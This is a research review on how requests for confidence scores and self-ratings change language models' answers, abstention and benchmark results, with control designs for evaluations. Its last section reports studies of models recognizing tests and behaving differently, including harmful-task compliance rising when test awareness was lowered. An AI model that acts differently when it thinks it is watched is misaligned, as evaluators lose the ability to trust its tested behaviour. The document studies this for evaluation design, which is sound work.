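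Models seem to respond much less when they are told only the penalty and have to work out the confidence threshold themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would get 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

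The loss was greatest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. With penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. All ten models scored better when Wang and colleagues had a program make the decision from the stated confidence. Because the models were overconfident, every score was still below the zero they would have earned by declining every question.

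This is consistent with the finding that confidence predicts abstention, because a model may decline the questions it is least sure about without declining more questions when the penalty for mistakes increases.

The prompt may also have contributed to the low abstention. It included the instruction to "provide your best answer in your own words", which is hard to reconcile with declining to answer. A second version kept that sentence and added an instruction to use confidence to decide whether to answer, but this had almost no effect. Both versions also included a request for a confidence level. If that request leads models to answer more often, as it seems to have done with GPT-5 mini in the I-CALM ablation, it could partly explain why the models seemed not to respond to penalties. Measuring how much it contributed would require a prompt without the request.

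GPT-5 mini also responded unevenly to the I-CALM payoffs. The table shows its coverage on PopQA as the payoff for declining rises, with a correct answer earning 1 point and a wrong one losing 1 point. All these prompts included the confidence request.

| Payoff for declining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Coverage without principles | Coverage with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
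| Not mentioned | 0.5 | 84.8% | not tested |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Mentioning a payoff for declining lowered coverage by 16 points, but quadrupling that payoff lowered it by only another 4. When the prompt included the principles, coverage was slightly higher at the largest payoff than at the smallest, although a larger payoff for declining should lower coverage. The model seems to have reacted mainly to the presence of a payoff rather than its size.

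More extreme payoffs gave similar results. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left coverage at 69%, although the confidence needed to justify answering rose from 0.7 to above 0.99. Offering 40 points for declining made the model much more cautious. It should have declined every question, since a correct answer earned only 1 point, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

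Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so it should not affect coverage. With the principles in the prompt, coverage was 56% with the original payoffs and 55%, 51% and 58% when Zong and colleagues multiplied them by 10, 100 and 1,000. This seven-point range is larger than the four-point range in the last column of the table, where the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

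## Questions about confidence after the answer

Suppose a model has answered "1869" to the Suez question, and the user sends one of three messages. "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" asks only for a score. "Please think again carefully" asks the model to review its answer. "Are you sure?" is worded as a question about confidence, but people often say it when they think an answer is wrong, so a model may treat it as a challenge. None of these messages can change the first answer, but they can change a later one, which may be the answer that a user relies on or a researcher grades.

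Most of the research is about asking a model to review its answer or challenging the answer it gave. The findings do not directly apply to asking for a confidence score, because that request does not ask for a new answer or suggest that the old one was wrong.

### Asking a model to review its answer

A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues showed that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, according to *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). In the FlipFlop experiment, also published in 2023, Laban and colleagues followed a model's answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" The models often changed their answers, and accuracy often fell, according to *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026).

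A second look raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, x the share of right answers that the model abandons, and y the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The accuracy of the second answers is

A − Ax + (1 − A)y,

which is higher than A only when y/x is greater than A/(1 − A). A model that gets 70% of its first answers right therefore has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

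Pawitan and Holmes (2024) measured these shares for three models in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They used 187 questions about what caused an event and 250 about whether an argument was logically valid, all with two possible answers. After each answer, they told the model to think again carefully.

| Model and questions | First answers right | Second answers right | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
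|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, causes | 67% | 66% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, arguments | 62% | 66% | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-4-turbo, causes | 70% | 60% | 51% | 86% |
| GPT-4-turbo, arguments | 66% | 45% | 83% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 2, causes | 68% | 45% | 80% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 2, arguments | 68% | 33% | 98% | 99% |

The models generally changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but usually not by enough to improve their accuracy. On the questions about causes, GPT-4-turbo was only 1.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Mistral reversed almost every answer about arguments, which took its accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing.

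Users can easily get the wrong impression if they ask for a review only after spotting a mistake. They would see GPT-4-turbo correct 98% of its errors about arguments, but would not see that it also abandons 83% of its right answers when asked to review them.

GPT-4-turbo changed its answers less often when a prompting method made it plan its reasoning before answering. It changed 20% of its answers about causes instead of 61%, and the review raised its accuracy from 71% to 76%.

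Accuracy can also rise without any real self-correction. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) sent the same follow-up nine times in a row. If the chance x that a right answer becomes wrong and the chance y that a wrong answer becomes right stay the same from turn to turn, accuracy approaches y/(x + y), whatever it was at the start. GPT-4.1 nano began at about 10% on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam and gained about two points, which random switching between options could explain.

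Gemini 1.5 Flash began at about 41% accuracy on mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell as low as 30.1% with "Think again", 36.4% with "Are you sure?" and 29.1% with "You are wrong". Accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points when He and colleagues only repeated the question, so the follow-ups caused most of the decline. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy less than "Think again" here, although it sounds more doubtful.

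### Asking whether a model is sure

Starting from the same first answers, Saadat and Nemzer separately tested the effects of a challenge, a contradiction and a request for a score. Four models answered 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
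| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers after "Are you sure?" and 30 after "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 after "Are you sure?" and 93 after "You are wrong!". A model's response to one kind of challenge is therefore a poor guide to its response to another.

Li and colleagues got a very different result for GPT-5.2. After a model answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, they gave it eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", a claim to be an expert, and a suggested wrong answer. On average, 96% of GPT-5.2's later answers were still right. Eight of the nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, which gave a wrong answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions, compared with 33 of 578 for GPT-5.1.

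The type of question may partly explain the conflicting findings on GPT-5.2, because checking a fact against four options is easier than redoing a long calculation. The amount of reasoning may also matter, but Saadat and Nemzer do not report how much their models did. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

More recent models still change their answers when challenged, at least when they reason little. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models on geometry and physics questions about images, mostly with reasoning set to low or off. Each model was shown its first answer and then either challenged or told "Please give your final answer." One challenge was "Are you sure about that? I think it might be different." The other two asserted a different answer, one with a reason and one without. The published rates combine all three challenges. The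 paper also gives rates with the effect of the neutral prompt subtracted, and the neutral columns below are derived from these.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, neutral prompt | Right answers abandoned, challenge | Wrong answers corrected, neutral prompt | Wrong answers corrected, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.1% | 8.3% | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.2% | 13.1% | 3.4% | 31.3% |
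| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 38.2% | 16.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1% | 39.0% | 3.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 59.9% |

The neutral prompt did very little harm and helped Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 correct a fair number of mistakes. The last column does not measure self-correction, because two of the three challenges gave the model the right answer whenever its own was wrong.

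The models' stated confidence barely reflected these reversals. In another experiment, Jawaid and colleagues showed each model three invented responses that all contradicted its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 66% of its correct answers, yet its average stated confidence rose from 0.92 to 0.95. No model's average changed by more than 0.08 under any condition.

In some reversals, the model's answer may change even though the conclusion in its reasoning does not. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model under repeated pushback still reaches the right conclusion in its reasoning, then gives a wrong final answer. The paper's strongest evidence comes from a single family of models, Qwen3.

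### How a model weighs its own answer against advice

A model that changes its answer after a challenge may have had little confidence in it, or may have given the challenge too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-turn experiment designed to tell these explanations apart. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In the second turn, it received another model's choice and stated accuracy, then made a final choice.

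The researchers invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no visible answer. They either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They measured Gemma's confidence from token probabilities and never asked it for a score.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. When the advice disagreed, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although the answer gave it no new information about the city.

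In an easy task with even and odd numbers, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one. Gemma rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. When the researchers told Gemma that another model had given the first answer, it changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so the effect of seeing the answer disappeared.

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's reaction to advice with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine two sources of evidence. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

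(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. In the tests with hidden answers, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. A fall 2.6 times as large would take 0.80 to about 0.36, and Gemma would switch.

Gemma even reacted to uninformative advice. When its initial confidence was 77%, it was as likely to switch as to keep its answer after a model with 50% accuracy on a two-option question disagreed. That disagreement should have had no effect, because such a model is no better than a coin toss. Some of this switching is ordinary instability, since Gemma also changed answers without any advice when its first answer was hidden.

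GPT-4o behaved similarly. It changed 0.7% of its answers when it could see them and received no advice, and 35.2% when it could not see them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones across all types of advice.

In an ordinary chat, the first answer stays visible to the model when the user asks for a confidence score. These results suggest that the model will tend to keep that answer unless the request sounds like disagreement.

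### Confidence as commitment to an answer

Models also tend to give higher confidence scores to answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a test of six open-weight models on four-option exam questions. The researchers inserted each option in turn, either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Ratings averaged 18 points higher on a percentage scale and 27 points higher on a scale of phrases when the answer appeared as the model's reply rather than in the user's message. The effect varied widely between models. On the percentage scale, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

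The paper recommends presenting answers as the user's, because this reduced calibration error by 18 points when the model gave its confidence as a percentage. That improvement is partly due to the test's design. Three of the four options the model rates are wrong, so anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will tend to improve its calibration. The benefit could be smaller when the model rates only its own best answer, which is right more often.

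If a rating partly expresses commitment, it should predict what a model does with its answer, in addition to whether the answer is right. As described earlier, non-reasoning models' ratings predicted whether they would later withhold an answer better than they predicted correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* extends this to four reasoning models on four sets of questions. The AUROC was higher for the later decision than for correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, typically by 0.16.

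This difference alone does not prove that ratings measure commitment. If the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withholds every answer rated below a cut-off, the rating will predict almost perfectly whether the model withholds an answer. It will predict correctness less well, because correctness also depends on information the model lacks.

Dharshan Kumaran, who wrote the paper, tested this explanation in the non-reasoning models by removing the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Token probabilities measure the evidence for an answer imperfectly, but if the remainder were just evidence they had missed, it should have predicted correctness too.

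The commitment seems to exist before anyone asks about it. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe read just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned the decision, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Because the prompt for the later decision did not include the rating, the experiment shows that ratings and decisions have a common source, but it cannot show whether giving a rating changes the decision.

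### A neutral request for a score

There seems to be no published experiment that asks a model for a confidence score, without challenging its answer or asking it to reconsider, and then compares its next answer with the one it would have given otherwise. There also seems to be none that compares an agent's later steps with and without such a request. Existing designs usually prevent the request from affecting what the model does next. Saadat and Nemzer ended the conversation after the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* held the answer fixed while asking about confidence again, and collected new answers in independent calls.

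Pawitan and Holmes came closest to testing this, using the questions about causes. They wrote a gentler request for a review, which explained that they always asked their model to double-check its answers. They sent it either straight after the answer or after first asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows how often each model then changed its answer.

| Model | Plain request to think again | Gentler request | Gentler request after a score |
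|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 71% | 1% |

Asking for a score made the models less likely to change their answers, and made Mistral far less likely to. One possible reason is that a model that has just claimed to be very confident then acts consistently with the claim. GPT-4-turbo fits this explanation, since it kept 72% of the answers it had rated at 95 or above and 39% of the others. Mistral doesn't fit it, since it kept 98% of the answers it had rated at 95 or above and all of the others. For Mistral, giving a score mattered more than what the score was.

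Any exchange between the answer and the review might have had the same effect. Pawitan and Holmes could have tested this by asking an unrelated question in the same place, but they did not. They also asked the models for betting odds instead of a score, and the published rates imply that GPT-4-turbo then kept about 37% of its answers, compared with 67% after a score. The form of the confidence question may therefore matter, although the request to think again may also have differed between the two cases.

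A result from Li and colleagues also suggests that the number itself may not matter much. They tried to make reasoning models more resistant to pushback by adding confidence scores to the conversation. The method failed, and random scores worked better than scores extracted from the model.

Mistral's second answers were as accurate as its first (68%) after it gave a confidence score, but its accuracy fell to 45% after a plain request to think again. The score helped because Mistral was bad at reviewing its answers. With a model that reviews well, the same tendency to keep an answer would prevent useful corrections.

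Jawaid and colleagues' neutral prompt provides some evidence about newer models, because it also asked for a confidence score and whether the answer had changed. On short-answer questions, none of the ten models abandoned more than about 2% of its right answers, so the confidence request cannot have caused many new errors there. Both the request and the second attempt may have contributed to the corrections, but their effects can't be separated because no version of the prompt left out the request. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 13% of its right answers after a similar prompt, while Claude Opus 5 abandoned none.

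These tests all end after one more answer, but an agent may take dozens more steps with its confidence score still in the context. It might stop checking its work after writing "95%", or run another search after writing "40%". The research-agent experiment described earlier measured a later rating, not whether the agent searched more or gave a different answer.

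## Designing evaluations that rely on self-report

Several prominent evaluations ask models for a confidence score or another self-rating while measuring something else, so any of these effects could have affected published results. The controls that would reveal them are mostly simple, though some need many questions.

### Benchmarks that ask for confidence

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collect an answer and a confidence score in the same reply. Their benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the system prompt tells the model to respond in three labelled lines:

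- "Explanation:", followed by the reasons for its choice
- "Answer:", followed by the answer itself
- "Confidence:", followed by "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer"

The request for confidence is in the original prompt, so it could influence both the explanation and the answer. Phan and colleagues calculate the benchmark's accuracy and calibration error from the same replies, and they report no run without that request.

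A second model, o3-mini, grades each answer and extracts the stated confidence. It is instructed to record 100% if the reply doesn't state one, which can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions right, states 50% confidence in four-fifths of its replies, and states none in the rest. The benchmark measures calibration error as the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy. This error would be 40% for the replies with a stated confidence and √(0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.9²) = 54% for all replies, with the missing values recorded as 100%.

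Anyone who adds a control without the confidence question to this benchmark should run both versions again. Contributors could generally submit a question only if several leading models had failed it, and Phan and colleagues note that models sometimes get such questions right by chance on a later attempt. Almost any new prompt would therefore seem to improve on the original attempts of the models used for screening.

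SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, keeps the measurements of accuracy and calibration further apart. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy in its main results and uses a separate prompt for calibration, which requests a best guess followed by a confidence score, in JSON. The paper doesn't report accuracy under the second prompt, so readers can't compare accuracy between the two prompts. The comparison would also be hard to interpret because asking for a best guess discourages abstention, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of the questions unanswered in the main results.

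Wei and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. This method doesn't need a confidence request, but they still used the calibration prompt, so the request could have affected these results too.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a newer version of SimpleQA, reduced to 1,000 questions with fewer errors and duplicates. It has no confidence request, so it could serve as one half of a control that omits the confidence question.

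ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each prompt requests an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in one JSON reply, and the paper has no comparison without the probability. Its rule for unusable replies is very different from the one in Humanity's Last Exam. A refusal counts as a random answer with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.19. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, so they would have had better Brier scores if they had refused every question.

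### Two kinds of validity

The confidence a model states in these benchmarks may not describe its uncertainty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks. The wording of the scale may also affect the score. ConfidenceBench's scale labels 25 as a random guess, and on questions with no knowable answer, models tended to state 25% even when they guessed right far more often than that. They may have recognized that they were guessing and copied the number the scale assigns to a guess.

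Accuracy measured while asking for confidence also may not match the model's accuracy when nobody asks. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right with the request and states 60% confidence each time, but would get 65% right without it. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, but the benchmark understates its ordinary accuracy by five percentage points. Calibration error is also no substitute for accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

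Kim and Kang offer a checklist that helps mainly with the first question. They recommend reporting the full prompt, the grading rule, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside calibration error. They also advise checking confidence scores with the prompt that people will use in practice. Answering the second question requires a run without the confidence request, or a way of asking that can't affect the answer.

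### Control designs

The easiest way to keep a confidence request from affecting measured accuracy is to make it in a separate call. The researcher sends the question as users would send it and saves the answer. She then sends the question, the saved answer and the confidence request in a second call, and keeps that exchange out of all later prompts. For Humanity's Last Exam, this would mean deleting the confidence line from the system prompt and asking for the confidence score after the model has answered.

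Asking for confidence in a separate call, after the model has answered, adds one short call per question. The score may differ from the one a joint prompt would produce, and if the provider hides the model's reasoning, the model has less information to draw on in the second call. This design avoids the effect of a joint request but doesn't measure it, so it cannot show whether older results from joint prompts are misleading.

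To measure how asking for confidence changes a model's answers, a researcher needs to run every question twice in new conversations, once with the confidence request and once with only that request deleted. She then counts how many answers go from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. She should run the two versions in random order. If she made all the calls with the request on Monday and the rest on Friday, an update to a commercial model in between could cause the difference. This design doubles the number of full answers she has to pay for.

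Comparison with the control measures the effect of everything that comes with the confidence request, including the extra text and the extra output field. A neutral question of equal length, such as the word count suggested earlier, helps separate the effect of answering any extra question from the effect of being asked about confidence. Suppose accuracy is 70% with no added question, 68% with the neutral question and 67.5% with the confidence request. Answering an extra question then accounts for 2 of the 2.5 lost points, and asking about confidence accounts for the other 0.5.

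The version with a neutral question adds a third set of answers, because it can't replace the version with no added question. Martorell and Bianchi would have missed the effect of asking about happiness if they had compared that question only with one about reply length, since both questions moved the probe scores equally.

To counterbalance the order of the fields, the researcher puts the answer field first in half the runs and the confidence field first in the other half. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) did something similar in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, where they offered 54 models choices between a gamble and a certain payment and swapped the two options in half the repetitions. Counterbalancing requires no extra runs if the researcher already repeats each question, but the results for each order should still be reported separately. If asking for the confidence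 score first lowers accuracy by four points and asking for it last has no effect, the average shows a two-point loss that doesn't occur with either order.

Asking a model for a self-report can also change how well another treatment works. In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a four-group design for studies in which an initial test might change how people respond to a treatment. Two groups take the initial test and two don't, and one group in each pair receives the treatment. With models, a self-report question replaces the initial test, and the treatment is whatever the researcher wants to evaluate, such as an instruction to double-check calculations. The accuracy figures in the table are invented.

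| | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence question first** | 78% | 74% |
| **No confidence question** | 73% | 72% |

The instruction adds four points when the model has first answered a confidence question, but only one point otherwise. A researcher who always asked about confidence would report a four-point gain to developers, but their users would see only a one-point gain because the model wouldn't be asked that question first.

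The design needs more answers than a simple comparison because the researcher has to run four versions of each question instead of two. She is also measuring a difference between two differences, which is noisier than either of them. If the two vary independently, she needs about twice as many questions as for a simple difference of the same size, and so about four times as many answers.

### How many questions a control needs

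Let d be the share of questions whose answers change between right and wrong when the researcher adds the request, and δ the resulting difference in accuracy. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, with a variance of d − δ². To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, she needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. Suppose 3% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so that d = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then

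n = 7.84 × 0.0499 / 0.0001 ≈ 3,900.

She needs far fewer questions if she uses the same ones in both versions. With different questions in each version and an accuracy of about 70%, she would need roughly 33,000 per version. But if the request changed 20% of the answers and accuracy still moved by only one point, she would need about 15,700 even with the same questions. The table shows the smallest accuracy difference each benchmark could detect with one run per version.

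| Benchmark | Questions | If 5% of answers change | If 20% of answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | 200 | 4.3 points | 8.7 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |

The ConfidenceBench figures are rough, because 5% of 200 questions is only ten changed answers.

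Researchers will often want to show that the request is harmless, but a non-significant result like that of Zhang and colleagues can't show this. To show that the request changes accuracy by less than one percentage point, a researcher has to rule out both a loss and a gain of that size. If the true effect is zero and 5% of answers change, this takes about 4,300 questions for an 80% chance of success.

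### Answers that change by chance

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so some answers will change even if the prompt stays the same. If a model has a chance p of getting a question right, two runs with the same prompt will give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. A researcher who finds that 5% of answers change when she adds a confidence request therefore needs to run the prompt without the request twice and count how many answers change between those runs. If 5% change there too, she has no evidence that the request changed any answers.

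Running each version several times reduces this noise. With k runs per version, the variance of the measured accuracy difference is roughly

(v + w/k) / n,

where w is the variance due to chance and v is the variance in the request's true effect from one question to another. In the earlier example, the two add up to about 0.05. If all of that is chance, four runs per version reduce the number of questions from 3,900 to about 980, though the total number of answers stays the same. If none of it is chance, extra runs don't help, and the researcher needs more questions. Extra runs are enough by themselves only if she just wants to know how the request affects the score on one particular benchmark.

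ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each question three times, and Fish and colleagues repeated most of theirs ten times. Phan and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. This removes most of the random variation, but a single run of this kind cannot show which answers were nearly tied. Any small change to the prompt could reverse those, whether or not it mentions confidence.

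### When a small effect matters

If asking for confidence lowers every model's score by one point, their ranking stays the same. A small effect is therefore unlikely to matter when ranking models that are many points apart, provided that it is similar for all of them. It matters more when scores are close. In the original results for Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2 scored 3.0%, so a very small difference in how they react to the confidence line could reverse their order.

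An effect that is the same for every model still matters when people compare results from different prompts. If one developer runs a benchmark with a line asking for the model's confidence and another runs it without that line, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the line.

Abstention is another exception, because a request can change coverage far more than it changes accuracy. In the I-CALM tests, GPT-5 mini answered more than twice as many questions with a confidence request as without one. SimpleQA and its successor summarize results with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right, C, with its accuracy on the questions it attempts. If A is the share it attempts, the score works out as

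F = 2C / (1 + A).

An extra attempt raises the F-score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini attempted 40.4% of the questions and got 17.3% of all questions right, for an F-score of 24.6%. Extra guesses would raise that score if just over 12% of them were right. Suppose a confidence request led the model to attempt another 30% of all the questions, and it got 30% of those extra questions right. With no new knowledge, its F-score would rise to 30.9%, above Claude Opus 4 (28.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.2%).

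The grading rules could add to this effect. In SimpleQA Verified, a reply that offers two possible answers without choosing between them counts as not attempted. A request for confidence in "your answer" might lead the model to choose one, and the reply would then count as an attempt.

The size of the effect also matters when a developer needs to know how often a product will be right. Most chatbots answer without being asked for a confidence score, so their developers need accuracy figures from prompts that don't ask for one. A developer who uses scores, for example to send doubtful answers to a person, should choose the cut-off score using the product's own prompt.

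### Self-ratings in welfare assessments

Developers also use self-ratings to assess model welfare, which concerns whether a model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes automated interviews in which the model rates its sentiment about its circumstances. Mythos 5.1's ratings were similar to those of other recent models and highly consistent across repeated interviews. *Model Welfare*, a summary of another Anthropic system card, describes seven Claude models' ratings on 18 topics. Most ratings were between 3 and 5, and the lowest were for model retirement and models' lack of input on their successors.

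Consistent ratings show that a question reliably produces the same number, but that number may not describe a state the model is in when nobody asks. Training could make a model give the same positive rating every time, a possibility Mythos 5.1 often raised in the interviews. Those statements are also self-reports, so they are open to the same doubt.

Confidence scores are easier to check than reports about welfare because the researcher knows which answers are right. For welfare, the best available check is to compare what the model says with evidence gathered without asking it. Anthropic therefore also looks at the emotional tone of models' behaviour during training and ordinary use. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports self-rated sentiment among the highest of any model it has tested, while the tone of its behaviour was neutral to mildly positive. Self-ratings and behaviour don't have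 to agree, since the interviews are about the model's circumstances and much of its ordinary behaviour is about tasks. With Mythos 5.1, negative emotion in ordinary use came almost entirely from failing at a task. Still, a high rating with no matching change in behaviour is weak evidence of greater wellbeing.

Models may also interpret the same question differently. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. According to the post, Anthropic thinks this is because Opus 5 considers that its interests could matter even if it isn't conscious. The higher number may therefore reflect a different view in moral philosophy and give no evidence of how the two models differ internally.

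Several of the controls for confidence scores also work for other self-reports. Researchers can ask for the rating in a copy of the conversation, so that it doesn't affect what happens next, and add a neutral rating question to see how the model uses the scale. They can also reverse the scale. A model that rates its happiness at 7 out of 9 should rate its unhappiness low, and if it answers 7 again, it may tend to answer 7 whatever the question.

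Researchers can then test whether the ratings predict behaviour. Fish and colleagues did this for attitudes to risk. They found that models' survey answers predicted how risky their advice was on human-written dilemmas, but their choices between gambles and certain payments did not. A welfare rating would be more convincing if, for example, models chose to avoid the kinds of tasks they rated badly.

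### Asking a model whether it is in a test

A safety test can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognizes the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Researchers can check for this by asking the model, "Do you think this is a test?" Asking before the behaviour they want to measure could change that behaviour, because the question introduces the idea of a test.

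Researchers can read a model's reasoning instead of asking it questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a second model detailed instructions for reading it. The second model must answer "yes" only if the reasoning itself expresses the belief being checked for, and it must treat "this question looks like an exam item" separately from "the user may be testing me". Asking the model directly could easily blur that distinction.

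This method misses any recognition of a test that the model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could detect test awareness in the activations of every model it examined, but that the models' outputs expressed it only partly. Probes also work without asking the model a question, but they require access to its activations.

It is less clear how much test awareness affects behaviour. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three open-weight models to raise or lower it. In QwQ-32B, the share of replies whose reasoning showed test awareness rose from 17.7% to 57.9% when they raised it and fell to 0.8% when they lowered it. The effect on harmful requests varied by model and task. Lowering awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out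 harmful tasks with realistic details. In contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Asking a model a question is a weaker intervention than editing its weights, but these results are a good reason not to ask before the test is over.

If researchers ask a model directly whether it was being tested, they should wait until it has finished the task and ask in a copy of the conversation. They should also ask the same question after ordinary conversations with users, because a model may say "yes" simply because the question suggests it. Suppose a model says "yes" after 60% of tests and 45% of ordinary conversations. It says "yes" only 15 percentage points more often after a test, so the 60% alone would overstate how well it recognizes tests.
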